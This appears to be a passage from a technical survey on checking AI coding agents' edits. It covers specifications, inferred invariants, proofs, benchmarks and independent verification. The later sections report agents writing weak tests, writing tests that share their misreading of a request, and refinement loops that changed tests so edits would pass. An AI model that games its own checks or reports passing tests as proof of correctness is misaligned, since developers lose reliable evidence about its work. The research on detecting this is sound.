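P1 expresses the request. P2 catches an edit that loses people, and P3 catches one that invents people or respells their names. The table applies these conditions to six possible outputs for `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]`. The last column adds the rule that the output must be a subsequence of the input, which means the input with zero or more items deleted and the rest kept in order.

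| Output | P1 | P2 | P3 | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` (no change) | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| `[]` | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| `["ann", "bo"]` (all lower case) | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| `["Ann", "Bo"]` (Reading A) | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| `["ann", "Bo"]` (Reading B) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| `["Bo", "Ann"]` (order swapped) | passes | passes | passes | fails |

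Both readings pass P1, P2 and P3. The old function always returned a subsequence of its input, so anyone deriving properties from the old code could easily add a rule requiring this. That rule rejects Reading B, which moves "ann" from the end of the list to the front, although the user never asked for the restriction. Without the rule, though, nothing in the table catches the swapped order. Comparing the edit with the old version mostly fills this gap, because an edit that generally reorders names will fail on lists without case variants.

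In code, "match, ignoring case" has to mean something definite, which brings back the question about ß. If every condition used `lower()`, P2 would reject an edit that merges "straße" and "STRASSE". If every condition used `casefold()`, P1 would reject an edit that keeps both. A check can accept either by using `lower()` in P1 and `casefold()` in P2:

```python
def check(names, result):      # names: a copy made before the run
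    low = [r.lower() for r in result]
    assert len(low) == len(set(low))                     # P1
    folded = {r.casefold() for r in result}
    assert all(n.casefold() in folded for n in names)    # P2
    assert set(result) <= set(names)                     # P3
```

P2 is now a weaker check, since it passes an edit that drops "Weiss" as a duplicate of "Weiß". Once a test or the user confirms that these are different people, P2 can use `lower()` too. The generator that puts a case variant into every list can supply inputs for all three conditions.

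### Relations between runs

A metamorphic relation is a required relation between the outputs of two or more related runs. It is useful when nobody can work out what any single output should be, but it is clear how the outputs should be related. For instance, a tester can check a sine function without a table of sines, because $\sin(x)$ must equal $\sin(\pi - x)$. For the names function, `dedupe(names + names)` should equal `dedupe(names)`. Both readings obey this relation, because repeating the whole list changes neither the first nor the last spelling of any name.

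Other plausible relations hold under only one reading. For example, a relation might require that adding "ANN" to the end of a list that already contains "Ann" leave the output unchanged. This holds under Reading A, but under Reading B the output changes from "Ann" to "ANN". Requiring only that the number of names in the output stay the same would allow both readings. Checking each relation against every reasonable reading before using it on the edit will catch such mistakes.

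A function is idempotent if running it on its own output changes nothing. Checking for idempotence can expose a common Python mistake. A function that deletes repeats from a list while looping over that list skips the item after each deletion. Given `["Ann", "ann", "ANN"]`, it deletes "ann", skips "ANN" and returns `["Ann", "ANN"]`. A second run deletes "ANN", so the two results differ. However, the old names function and a function that always returns an empty list are both idempotent, so the check is useful only alongside stronger conditions.

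A round-trip check applies an operation and then its inverse, and tests whether the original data comes back. If a program saves and loads a list of names, the loaded list should equal the saved one. This one-line condition exercises a lot of code, but it misses mistakes that cancel out, such as using the same wrong text encoding in both directions. It also fails when an edit discards information on purpose. If the agent makes the loading code remove names that differ only in case, a saved list with both "Ann" and "ann" will correctly load with only one of them, and the check will fail.

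P1 also works as an invariant for stored names, as in the address book. A program that checks P1 at the start and end of every operation may detect damage when it happens, long before a user sees a wrong output.

### Conditions inferred from runs

Writing conditions by hand takes time, so researchers have long tried to generate them. Daikon fills templates, such as "this list is in ascending order", with a program's variables and keeps the conditions that held while the program ran. It needs no description of the program's purpose, but the conditions it finds depend heavily on which inputs the program received.

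*ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) ran Daikon on nine C++ data structures and reviewed the 47 invariants it produced. Seven were false. One was that the elements of a vector (a kind of list) are always in ascending order, which Daikon inferred because the tests happened to add numbers in that order. Another was that a queue's capacity is always 10. All seven also passed a separate set of tests, which built similar data. The 40 true invariants included 27 requiring a pointer to be valid and never change, and six requiring a count not to be negative, conditions that hardly any faulty edit would violate.

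Like tests recorded from existing code, Daikon's conditions preserve existing bugs. On the old names function, a tool of this kind might record that every distinct string in the input appears in the output, which is the behaviour the user wants to change. Such a condition can catch a fault only if a later run behaves differently from the earlier ones.

Postconditions inferred from faulty code can distinguish it from the fixed code, but they rarely do. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, ran Daikon on the faulty versions of Java methods with 101 known bugs, each of which at least one of two other techniques had caught. They used the projects' tests, except those that reveal the bugs. Daikon produced postconditions for 78 of the bugs, but only three postconditions distinguished the faulty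 code from the fixed code, and two of those were false in general. One of those two required a result close to 1.0 or 1.5, the values that came up in the tests, although the fixed method can return many other positive numbers.

### Conditions written from text

A language model can write a condition from a comment or a request, so the condition can contradict the code. For example, a method in one Java library wraps text, and its comment describes `width` as the number of characters to display per line. GPT-4 turned this into a postcondition that no line of the output is longer than `width`. The method violated this postcondition because it padded every line after the first without allowing for the extra length.

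This bug comes from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects that includes the faulty and fixed versions of the code. Endres and colleagues used 525 of these bugs, which involved changes to 840 methods. They gave two models, GPT-4 and StarChat, the comments for each method, either alone or with the faulty code, and asked for ten postconditions each time. They counted a bug as caught if at least one postcondition passed every test on the fixed version and failed at least one on the faulty version. The models' postconditions caught 64 bugs, or 12.2%.

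The 12.2% figure pools both models and both prompts, so each method had up to 40 chances. The best single combination, GPT-4 with comments and faulty code, caught 47 bugs (9%). The experiment also eliminated bad postconditions by using the fixed code, which a developer with an unreviewed edit doesn't have. With the best combination, a single postcondition compiled 73% of the time and accepted the fixed code 39% of the time, so nearly half of the postconditions that compiled would have rejected correct code. GPT-4 is now old and newer models may do better, but the 12.2% counts bugs that at least one postcondition could expose, and a developer would still need a way to identify that postcondition.

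Many generated conditions are true but weak. Endres and colleagues sorted 900 postconditions for short Python exercises into categories and measured how many wrong programs each category detected. The most common category, which appeared in 47% of the postconditions, checked only the result's data type, such as whether it was an integer. These checks detected on average 14% of the wrong programs that a model had naturally produced. Checks that part of the result equalled another expression detected 82%, but appeared in only 17.5% of the postconditions. In the names example, "the output is a list of strings" would be a typical weak condition. Postconditions of this sort also apply only when a method returns normally, so they missed most of the bugs in which the method should have raised an error, or raised one it shouldn't have.

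ClassInvGen uses GPT-4o to write invariants for data structures. One of its test cases is a balanced search tree, in which the heights of the two branches below any node may differ by at most one. The model reads the code and comments, then writes candidate invariants and tests that call the structure's operations without stating any expected results. The tool runs these tests, checks each invariant before and after every operation, sends failing invariants back to the model for up to three repairs, and discards any that still fail. Without this filter, 77% of the invariants passed a hidden set of tests, compared with all of them when it was used. The invariants also caught 118 of the 1,057 planted faults that the structures' own tests had missed.

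The filter discards any of the model's invariants that the code violates, so it is reliable only if the code is right. Sun and colleagues had corrected a few faults in the data structures beforehand, so they could safely treat a failing invariant as wrong. Someone checking an edit can't safely do the same. If the filter runs on an old address book that allows both "Ann" and "ann", it will discard the invariant that the user has just asked for. If it runs on the agent's edit, it will discard any true invariant that the edit violates. For an edit, it would be better to show a person the invariants that conflict with the code.

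Reviewing generated invariants takes some effort. ClassInvGen produced 56 invariants for a class of about 1,600 lines in Z3, a widely used program for solving logical formulas. One of Z3's authors judged 11 of them to be distinct, correct and useful, including two that Z3's developers had already written and the researchers had hidden from the model. Another five were correct but of limited use, 16 were correct but useless, two were wrong and the rest were repeats.

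A user's request usually describes what the program should do for people, without mentioning its methods and variables. Ma and Eistv (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tested whether models can write oracles from such descriptions. They took ten bugs from one Defects4J project and used the developers' fix for each to write a non-technical requirement describing the correct behaviour. They also wrote a reference oracle by hand. Five models then wrote oracles from the requirement and the method's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output), without seeing any code or examples. On average, the models' verdicts matched the reference oracle's on 66% (Mistral-7B) to 89% (DeepSeek-V3) of test cases.

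Accuracy varied widely between bugs. All five models were perfect on a time-zone lookup and did badly on a rule for choosing a number type by counting digits. Ma and Eistv found no clear relation between a requirement's ambiguity and the accuracy of the oracles, but in what they call a pilot, they had an LLM rate the ambiguity of only ten requirements, too few to rule one out. The reference oracle, like any reference fix, also reflects only one reading of the requirement.

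When a model instead sees the code but no requirement, its assertions often reject correct code. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026), two models wrote the missing assertions for tests that reveal 36 recent Java bugs. When the models saw the whole faulty class, 71% of their assertions failed on the faulty version, but only 58% passed on the correct version. About 76% of the assertions compiled, so roughly a quarter of those that ran rejected correct code.

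### Measuring soundness and completeness

Soundness (rejecting nothing correct) is worth little without some completeness (rejecting what is incorrect). The condition "true" is perfectly sound, since it accepts everything, and useless. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, estimates both properties from known tests, without needing any implementation. Let $T$ be a set of tests, each an input $i$ with its correct output $o$, and let $\varphi$ be the specification. Then $\varphi$ is sound with respect to $T$ if $\varphi(i, o)$ is true for every test. To measure completeness, a tool changes each correct output in several ways to make a set $T'$ of pairs $(i, o')$, and computes

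$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|\{(i, o') \in T' : \varphi(i, o') \text{ is false}\}|}{|T'|}$$

Lahiri applied this to specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One task was to find the common elements of two arrays, and GPT-4 had written a specification with two conditions on the result $r$ for arrays $a$ and $b$. The result must contain no repeats, and

$$\forall x:\ x \in r \Rightarrow (x \in a \wedge x \in b)$$

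This specification accepts wrong results, although it looks right and was labelled strong when it was first published. It scored only 0.6. For the arrays `[3,4,5,6]` and `[5,7,4,10]`, the correct result `[4,5]` satisfies it, but so do `[4]` and `[5]`. The formula requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but it doesn't require every common element to be in the result, so an empty list satisfies it for any two arrays. Replacing "implies" ($\Rightarrow$) with "if and only if" ($\Leftrightarrow$) fixes this. In the names example, the same mistake would be writing P1 and P3 but forgetting P2.

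Lahiri's tool could process 64 of the 153 specifications. With few exceptions, those that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those they had labelled weak scored below it. The tool also revealed at least two weak specifications that people had labelled strong, as well as errors in the tests, one of which gave 25 as the cube of 5. Its simple parser couldn't handle most of the specifications it failed to process, but some contained recursive definitions or statements that a value exists, which the verifier struggled to evaluate on concrete examples. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) applies a similar idea to preconditions, accepting a proposed precondition only if it gives the right verdict on both permitted and forbidden inputs.

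When the intended behaviour is unsettled, a higher completeness score isn't always better. Suppose a test gives `["Ann", "Bo"]` as the output for `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]`, and a tool makes five altered outputs:

- `["Ann"]` and `["Bo"]`, which P2 rejects;
- `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]`, which P1 rejects;
- `["Ann", "Bo", "Cy"]`, which P3 rejects;
- `["ann", "Bo"]`, which all three conditions accept.

Adding the subsequence rule raises the score from 4/5 to 5/5, because the rule rejects the last output, which is Reading B. This would be a real improvement if the user had confirmed the expected output, but if a model had supplied it, the higher score would only mean that the specification now matches the model's guess. The soundness measure has the same limitation, since no test in the set would show that the subsequence rule rejects an output the user might want. Both measures therefore work best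 with tests that a user has approved, such as those TiCoder collects.

The altered outputs also have to resemble real mistakes. Lahiri's tool drops an element or adds a random number. A specification could catch all such changes and still miss the errors that programmers and models make. Other researchers use faulty programs instead of altered outputs. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), for example, counts a set of postconditions as complete only if the set detects every faulty variant of the method.

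### What a proof adds

A test checks a condition on the inputs it runs, whereas a proof covers every input that meets the precondition. The following version of the names function shows how this works:

```python
def dedupe(names):
    kept, seen = [], set()
    for n in names:
        if n.lower() not in seen:
            seen.add(n.lower())
            kept.append(n)
    return kept
```

To prove P1, a programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after each pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that no two names in `kept` have the same lower-case form, and that `seen` contains exactly the lower-case forms of the names in `kept`. Both collections are empty before the first pass, so the invariant holds. Each pass either changes nothing or adds a name whose lower-case form is new, so the invariant still holds. By induction it holds after the last pass, however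 long the list is, and P1 follows. A verifier such as Dafny's turns each of these steps into a logical formula and uses a solver such as Z3 to check it.

A proof covers all inputs rather than a sample of them. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues give the example of a fault that affects one input in 10,000, which 1,000 independent random tests have about a 90% chance of missing. They also describe a fault in Java's standard binary search that went unnoticed for nearly a decade because no one had tested it with a large enough array. The code added two positions before halving the sum, and for very large arrays the sum exceeded the largest number the variable could hold.

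A proof could have caught that fault, but only if its model of the program included the limit on integer size. Similarly, a proof about `dedupe` depends on a correct description of Python's `lower()`. Even with a perfect model, a proof doesn't show that the specification is the intended one. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) warns that a wrong program can pass verification if the specification is too weak, and a correct program can fail if it is too strong. It argues that as agents get better at writing code and proofs, translating the user's intention into a specification becomes the bottleneck.

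### Checking code, documentation and specification against one another

One response is to check whether separate descriptions of the program agree. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, start with a function's code, its docstring and its annotations, by which they mean formal preconditions and postconditions. Their system, also called Clover, makes six checks with GPT-4 and Dafny:

1. Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations.
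2. GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations alone, and Clover compares its outputs with the original's on five inputs.
3. GPT-4 writes new code from the docstring alone, for the same comparison.
4. GPT-4 writes new annotations from the docstring alone, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the originals.
5. GPT-4 writes a new docstring from the annotations, and a separate call to GPT-4 judges whether it means the same as the original.
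6. GPT-4 writes a new docstring from the code, for the same judgement.

Clover accepts a function only if it passes all six checks. Regenerating the code from its annotations catches weak annotations, because one like "the result is a list" doesn't give enough information to write the right code. The evaluation used 60 small textbook programs in Dafny and four wrong versions of each. The code in every wrong version still satisfied its annotations, so a verifier alone would have accepted all 240, but Clover accepted none. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 (87%) when each check had ten attempts and needed to pass only once. GPT-4's mistakes in Dafny syntax caused most of the false rejections.

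Clover can't handle 17 of the 50 programs in a separate set. It rejected nine of the other 33, and six of those nine were wrong. All 24 that it accepted were correct.

Clover requires the docstring and annotations to determine a unique output for every input. Two of the 17 excluded programs had docstrings that didn't do this, and the names request doesn't either. If an agent follows Reading B and uses the user's sentence as the docstring, GPT-4 will probably write code for Reading A from that sentence. The outputs will then differ, and Clover will reject an edit the user may have wanted. An edit for Reading A would pass this check more easily, but only because GPT-4 follows the convention.

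An agent may instead misunderstand the request and write the code, docstring and annotations to match its misunderstanding. Clover should then accept all three because they agree. Sun and colleagues left this case out of their wrong versions, on the grounds that changing all three consistently produces a correct program for a different task. That is reasonable for testing consistency, but the zero false acceptances therefore provide no evidence about misread requests.

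Another approach is to have the user confirm the specification. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system that does this for Ansible, a language administrators use to configure computers remotely. The specification is a formal query, which is precise but uses wording close to ordinary language, and Astrogator checks the generated code against it. On 21 tasks, it proved correct code correct in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. One generated program was meant to change an environment variable (a named setting) but looked for any line that began with the variable's name, so setting `key` could have overwritten `keys`.

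Councilman and colleagues don't expect the query to capture everything. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of programs the user would accept and $[\![s]\!]$ the set that satisfies specification $s$, they expect

$$[\![s]\!] \supseteq \mathcal{U}$$

The specification should be sound but may be incomplete. For example, a request to create a file may leave out its owner and contents. P1 to P3 are incomplete in this way, since they accept both readings and a few outputs that no user would want. The approach is more practical for Ansible because its operations are limited and well documented, so a query can use the same concepts as the user. A query language for general Python code would have to cover far more.

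### Proofs for benchmark patches

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that benchmarks for coding models should require proofs as well as tests. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on Verina and VeriBench, two sets of small programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. Each task came with a formal specification and tests, and each model wrote one program per task. If the program compiled and passed the tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification. If all 50 failed, it had another 50 to prove that the program violated the specification on some permitted input.

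| Outcome | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Failed tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Total | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |

Of the 382 programs that passed the tests, the models proved 66 correct and none incorrect. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the undecided programs are probably correct, and every one they inspected was. The experiment therefore measures how hard it was for these models to produce a proof, and provides no evidence that the tests passed faulty code. Used to check edits, this procedure would have left 83% of the test-passing programs undecided, even though they were small, self-contained functions with a specification already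 written. Newer models may well find more of the proofs.

The evidence that specifications catch what tests miss comes from six case studies by Amrollahi and colleagues. They chose bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects, where the faulty code had passed the project's own tests. For each bug, they wrote a Lean specification by hand, based on the issue, and proved that the fixed code satisfied it and the faulty code didn't. One bug was in a function in the mathematics library SymPy that should generate derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so it worked only when the list was already in order. For the list `[1,0]`, it accepted `[1,0]`, even though no item had moved.

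The specification required every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original list at every position. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that code that rejected every rearrangement would also satisfy it. The common-elements specification had the same flaw, but here they chose it deliberately to isolate one bug. The six specifications were short, with a median length of 28 lines, but the people who wrote them already knew the bug and its fix. They also selected the six from about twenty attempts, some of which relied on assumptions that didn't hold in the rest of the project. The case studies show that short specifications can separate known bugs from their fixes, which is easier than finding an unknown bug in a new edit.

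*SWE-Proof* (2026) extends proofs to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. Its pipeline starts from each task's known solution and produces a specification, an implementation and a proof, replacing the surrounding software with explicit assumptions. Around a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were flawed. Supplying a structured specification in ordinary language didn't eliminate these flaws, and *SWE-Proof* identifies writing the formal specification as the main unsolved problem.

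This result is much stronger evidence against relying on tests alone than the Lean experiment is, because a quarter is a large share and the edits are realistic. But the pipeline has the same drawbacks as a reference fix. A specification derived from one solution may require more than the issue did, and a developer waiting for an agent's edit has no solution to derive one from.

### Cost, side effects and concurrency

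Proofs have worked well where the intended behaviour is precise and stable. Lahiri's later paper on intent formalization describes 3DGen, which turns published descriptions of network formats into formal specifications and then generates code that is correct by construction. It has produced verified parsers (programs that read structured data) for 20 standard formats. The effort is easy to justify because many programs depend on such parsers and a fault in one can be a security hole.

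Writing a specification is harder to justify for an ordinary edit than for a benchmark. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that the effort is acceptable because people write the specification once and then use it to evaluate every later model. A developer judges an agent's edit only once, so the effort is worthwhile only if the specification stays valid through later edits. An invariant such as "no two stored names match, ignoring case" is more likely to last than a full description of one function. Amrollahi and colleagues also argue that a specification is easier to review than a test suite, because reviewers may disagree about whether it captures the intention but not about what it means. This applies only to reviewers who can read Lean, and few users who write one-line requests can.

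Side effects make specifications longer. A postcondition for `dedupe` describes the returned list, but a function that updates a database also needs conditions stating what it must not change. If the specification of "delete this contact" requires only that the contact be gone, an edit that empties the whole address book will satisfy it. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events at unpredictable times, and lists side effects, changing state and concurrency among the open problems.

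Concurrency can break an invariant even when each operation is correct on its own. Suppose two users add "Ann" and "ann" to a shared address book at the same time. If both operations check for a matching name, ignoring case, before either adds one, neither finds a match and the book ends up with both names. A proof that considers one operation at a time would miss this, as would most tests. The proof has to cover every order in which the steps of the two operations can interleave, or show that a lock prevents them from overlapping. Amrollahi and colleagues describe the infrastructure for proofs about multi-file, stateful and concurrent code as still being built.

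When a proof takes too much effort, a program can check the same condition as it runs. This covers the inputs that users send, including those that no test generator produced, and can stop the program before it stores damaged data. But it slows the program and detects a fault only once a user has triggered it. Checking the whole address book after every addition is fast for a hundred names but may be too slow for a million, in which case the program can compare only the new name with the stored ones.

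## Keeping the checks independent of the agent

An agent that edits code can also write tests, postconditions and invariants for its edit, then report that they all pass. This report can mislead a developer in three ways. The tests may check almost nothing. They may repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the request, so that incorrect code passes. Or they may be sound, but the agent can see them and may work towards passing them while neglecting the rest of the request.

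### Tests that check almost nothing

A test that runs the code without examining the result can fail only if the code crashes or hangs. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) estimated how often agents write such tests. They collected 86,156 changes to test files from 33,596 pull requests on GitHub by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. For each file, a program extracted the lines the agent had added and searched them for the assertions that common testing frameworks use.

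Banik and colleagues sorted the changes into five weak categories and three strong ones. A change is weak if it contains no assertion, or if it only:

- checks that a result exists;
- checks that a condition is true, without comparing a value;
- checks that the code called a particular function;
- compares the output with a saved snapshot.

A change is strong if it compares a value with an expected one or checks for an error, a type or an item in a collection. By this classification, 80.2% of the changes were weak, 11.3% compared values, and 5.7% combined two or more kinds of strong check.

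The table applies these definitions to six tests of the names function. Each test first runs `result = dedupe(["Ann", "Bo", "ann"])`. The helper `no_case_repeats` checks P1, the condition that no two names in the output are the same when case is ignored.

| Assertion | Category | Old function | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | weak | passes | passes | passes |
| `assert result is not None` | weak | passes | passes | passes |
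| `assert "Bo" in result` | strong | passes | passes | passes |
| `assert result == ["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` | strong | passes | fails | fails |
| `assertTrue(no_case_repeats(result))` | weak | fails | passes | passes |
| `assert len(result) == 2` | strong | fails | passes | passes |

Matching patterns in the text of a test can't show whether the test checks the right thing. The fourth assertion counts as strong, although it requires the behaviour the user wants to change. The fifth counts as weak because it only checks that a condition is true, even though this is what the user asked for. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that an equality check may test the wrong property, and that their categories don't account for failures a test detects without an assertion, such as crashes. On a sample of 384 changes, the program's category matched the human reviewers' 86.7% of the time.

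The 80.2% figure probably also overstates the problem, because the program analyzed only added lines. An agent that adds a few lines of setup to a file full of good assertions gets a weak score. New files don't have this problem, and the share of them with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly describes one agent. The data end in July 2025, and later versions of the agents may write better tests.

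The share of changes with strong checks varied less by type of task, from 18.2% for new features to 24.9% for testing tasks and 25.6% for bug fixes. Banik and colleagues suggest that developers get better tests when they explicitly ask for verification, but the researchers couldn't see the prompts, and most changes for testing tasks still lacked strong checks.

A project can automatically flag new test files that contain no assertions. For an edit, running each new test on the old code as well is more informative. The first four tests in the table pass on the old function, so they provide no evidence that the agent made the requested change, though the third could still catch an edit that loses Bo. Failing on the old code isn't enough either, since `assert result == []` also fails there. Planting faults in the code, which the next section covers, tests an assertion more thoroughly.

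### When the code and the tests share a misreading

Suppose an agent interprets "differ only in case" as applying only to the first letter of a name. It writes code that merges "Ann" with "ann" but keeps "ANN" as a separate name, and a test that uses only "Ann" and "ann". The test has a strong assertion, fails on the old function and passes on the new one, but it doesn't expose the error because it is based on the same misreading as the code.

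Coding assistants misunderstand requests often enough to matter. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) had a language model label conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. The model labelled 20% of the engineers' messages as expressing dissatisfaction, not counting messages that opened a task. It attributed 56.6% of the complaints to faulty execution and 21.1% to misunderstood requests. These figures exclude misunderstandings that the engineers didn't notice, which are the ones the tests are most likely to hide.

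A formal specification can contain the same mistake as the code. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) describes a generated patch that either returned a Double (a decimal number) or raised an error. The generated specification required the result to equal the input text converted to a Double. Both were wrong, but the patch passed because the relevant tests checked only for a Double. The paper concludes that a person has to be available to correct the patch or the specification.

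*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's edit passes a test that the same model wrote but fails tests the model was not shown. It used TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark includes only tasks whose developer-written tests fail before the developers' fix, pass after it and run some of the changed code (*Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, 2025).

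For each task, a tool called Agentless wrote an edit from the issue and the old code, and another tool, e-Otter++, used the same model and material to write a test. Ahmed and colleagues then ran the withheld tests on the edits that passed this test. The withheld tests included the developers' tests for the issue and older tests of existing behaviour.

If an edit failed its generated test, a refinement loop tried to make the two agree. The model received the test, the changed functions and the logs, decided whether the code or the test was at fault, and revised the faulty one. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds and stopped once the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code.

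| Model and stage | Edits that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first edits | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first edits | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The percentages rose only slightly, but edits that passed only after refinement were much less likely to be right than those that passed at the first attempt. Refinement added 22 passing edits for each model, and about 60% of these failed the withheld tests (14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o). Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, since refinement began only where the first edit had failed. In four of Claude's 22 cases and six of GPT-4o's, the loop had changed the test, which makes agreement easier to reach without improving the code.

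In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, an administration page displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked one value, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The first edit failed this test. The refined edit passed by converting the value to JSON, but it displayed a placeholder if the conversion failed. The developers' test also included a value that can't be converted, which the page was supposed to display in Python's notation, so the refined edit failed that test.

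The Django test was too narrow, but what it did check wasn't based on a misreading. Ahmed and colleagues didn't determine how many failures came from weak tests and how many from weak edits, so the 22% and 33% are not rates of shared misreading. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, describe them as the rate of disagreement between generated tests and a benchmark's judgement, for two particular models. Withheld tests can also be faulty or require something the issue doesn't mention, as the next section explains. The experiment used two models that are now old, and it had no condition in which a different model wrote the tests, so it can't show how much of the problem came from using the same one.

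### Agreement among a model's own outputs

Agreement among many generated programs and tests may seem like strong evidence, even if a single generated test is weak. CodeT uses this agreement to select code, having a model write many programs and tests for one task. A program gains support from the tests it passes and from other programs that pass the same tests, and CodeT returns a program with the most support.

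Candidate edits from one model can agree and all be wrong, and tests from the same model can share their mistake. Comparing the edits usually catches a careless slip, because the other edits are unlikely to contain the same one, but it can't catch a wrong interpretation that most of the edits and tests share. A later section covers how much less useful dependent checks are than independent ones.

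Giving copies of a model different roles doesn't solve the problem. *Nexus*, a system from Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, works out the expected output for a given test input from a description of the function. In a preliminary study, Huang and colleagues found that roughly 80% or more of a model's faulty tests had a wrong expected output rather than a bad input. Nexus therefore takes several steps to get the output right:

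1. A model proposes an expected output for each input.
2. Four agents criticise the proposals. One compares them with the description, one looks for edge cases, one checks general properties of the result, and one traces a likely algorithm by hand.
3. A fifth agent settles their disagreements.
4. A model writes its own version of the function from the description, and Nexus runs the proposed tests on it.
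5. If a test fails, a model uses the error to revise the expected output, and Nexus runs the test again.

Nexus's extra work improves accuracy. With GPT-4.1-mini on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 57.7% of Nexus's expected outputs were correct, compared with 46.3% for CANDOR, an earlier system whose agents only discuss. Discussion alone can be less accurate than asking the model directly. With a 32-billion-parameter model on MBPP, accuracy was 53% when the model answered directly, 17% with CANDOR and 74% with Nexus.

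Huang and colleagues criticise CANDOR because its agents all share one interpretation of the documentation. A model writes the code in step 4 from the same documentation, although they call that code a source of truth independent of it. Running the code can correct a calculation error, which may account for most of the improvement, but it can't correct a misreading that the code shares. Step 5 can then spread the misreading to tests that avoided it. If the generated function keeps the first spelling, a test that expects `["ann", "Bo"]` will fail, and Nexus will revise the test until it expects `["Ann", "Bo"]`, removing the one output that might have prompted a question to the user.

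Human programmers have a milder form of this problem. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs. Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracles, which call for a second version written by a different team, are therefore also weaker than they seem. Copies of one model share their training as well as the request, so there is even less reason to expect their mistakes to be independent.

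### What independent evidence requires

*Who Verifies the Builder?* applies ideas from safety-critical software, where standards require people other than the developers to verify a system. It calls the agent that writes the code the builder, and gives the checking to a separate verifier, which is also an AI system. Five rules keep them apart:

- The builder's own tests never count as evidence for release by themselves.
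- The verifier withholds its tests from the builder. When it finds a fault, it sends back only the input, the program's behaviour and the requirement that the behaviour violates.
- The verifier writes its first tests from the specification, before it sees the code.
- The verifier doesn't repair the code, because it would then have a stake in the result.
- The final report lists what remains unverified, and a person decides whether to release the software.

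Using a second agent to verify the builder's edits doesn't by itself make the check independent. If the verifier reads the builder's code, tests or explanation first, it may adopt the builder's interpretation. The builder's process also shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and nobody should reward the verifier for a passing result.

The paper tests part of this scheme on three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Verifiers then wrote tests for the same services, and the study measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected.

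| Author of the tests | Share of planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Claude in a fresh context, from the specification only | 90.6% |
| Claude in a fresh context, from the specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Claude in a fresh context, from the specification first and then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification first and then the code | 85.1% |

The verifier had a fresh context, so it saw none of the builder's conversation or reasoning. When Claude worked from the specification first and then the code, it detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did and one less often, with no difference on the other 34. One requirement concerned retried payments, which the service recognises by a key. The builder correctly tied the key to the user rather than to the user's current session, but never tested this. Without such a test, the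 builder's tests missed two planted faults that tied data to the session in all ten opportunities to catch them, while the fresh verifier caught them in six.

These results support the use of a fresh context, but they provide little evidence about shared misreadings, because the builder had understood the requirements and its final program was correct every time. It just hadn't tested all of them. Extra effort may also explain some of the gain. The best verifier used about 126,000 more tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) than the builder alone, and it was shown a few planted changes that its tests had missed, so it could add tests for them. The result for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that using a different company's model is useless, because the study compared only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many tokens.

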